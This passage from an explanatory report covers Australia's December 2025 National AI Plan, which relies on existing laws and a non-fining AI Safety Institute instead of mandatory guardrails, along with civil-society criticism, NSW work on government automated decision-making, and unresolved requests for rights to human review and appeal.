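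The government's National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 ended that expectation. The government chose to rely on existing laws and leave existing regulators responsible for AI in their own fields. This was closest to option 1, but without a commitment to write the ten guardrails into those laws. The government also announced an AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced systems and advise regulators but have no power to issue fines. Official guidance had already made the voluntary route lighter in October 2025 by condensing the voluntary standard's ten guardrails into six practices.

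Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) accused the government of giving in to "Big Tech". The group liked parts of the plan, including more power for regulators and a continued ambition to reform privacy law, but considered them aspirations without concrete commitments. It still wanted separate AI legislation.

The guardrails had not become law by April 2026, according to *Australian Mandatory AI Guardrails Framework*, an anonymous wiki entry. The entry is a weak source and misdates the proposals paper by a year, but its account is consistent with the December plan.

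Government's own use of automated decisions is being handled separately. The federal Attorney-General's Department consulted on it, and the Law Society of NSW's committees contributed, according to *The latest developments in law reform advocacy February 2025* (2025) in the society's journal, LSJ. The committees drew attention to the NSW Ombudsman's work mapping the growing use of such systems in the state's public sector. In November 2025 the Information and Privacy Commission NSW, the state's information and privacy regulator, published *Desktop Review of AI or ADM use within AIGs and PMPs* (2025), which examines how agencies deal with AI in their information guides and privacy plans. For someone stopped by state police, this work may eventually matter more than anything in the federal plan.

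Most of the council's remaining requests on enforcement are unresolved. The 2024 Act gave people no general right to human intervention in an automated decision and no low-cost, independent appeal against one. The federal government had earlier agreed that people should be able to ask how an organisation reached such a decision, but left that for a later round of privacy reform. The moratorium is the request furthest from being met, because the December plan lets organisations keep using a new technology while regulators work out whether the law covers it.
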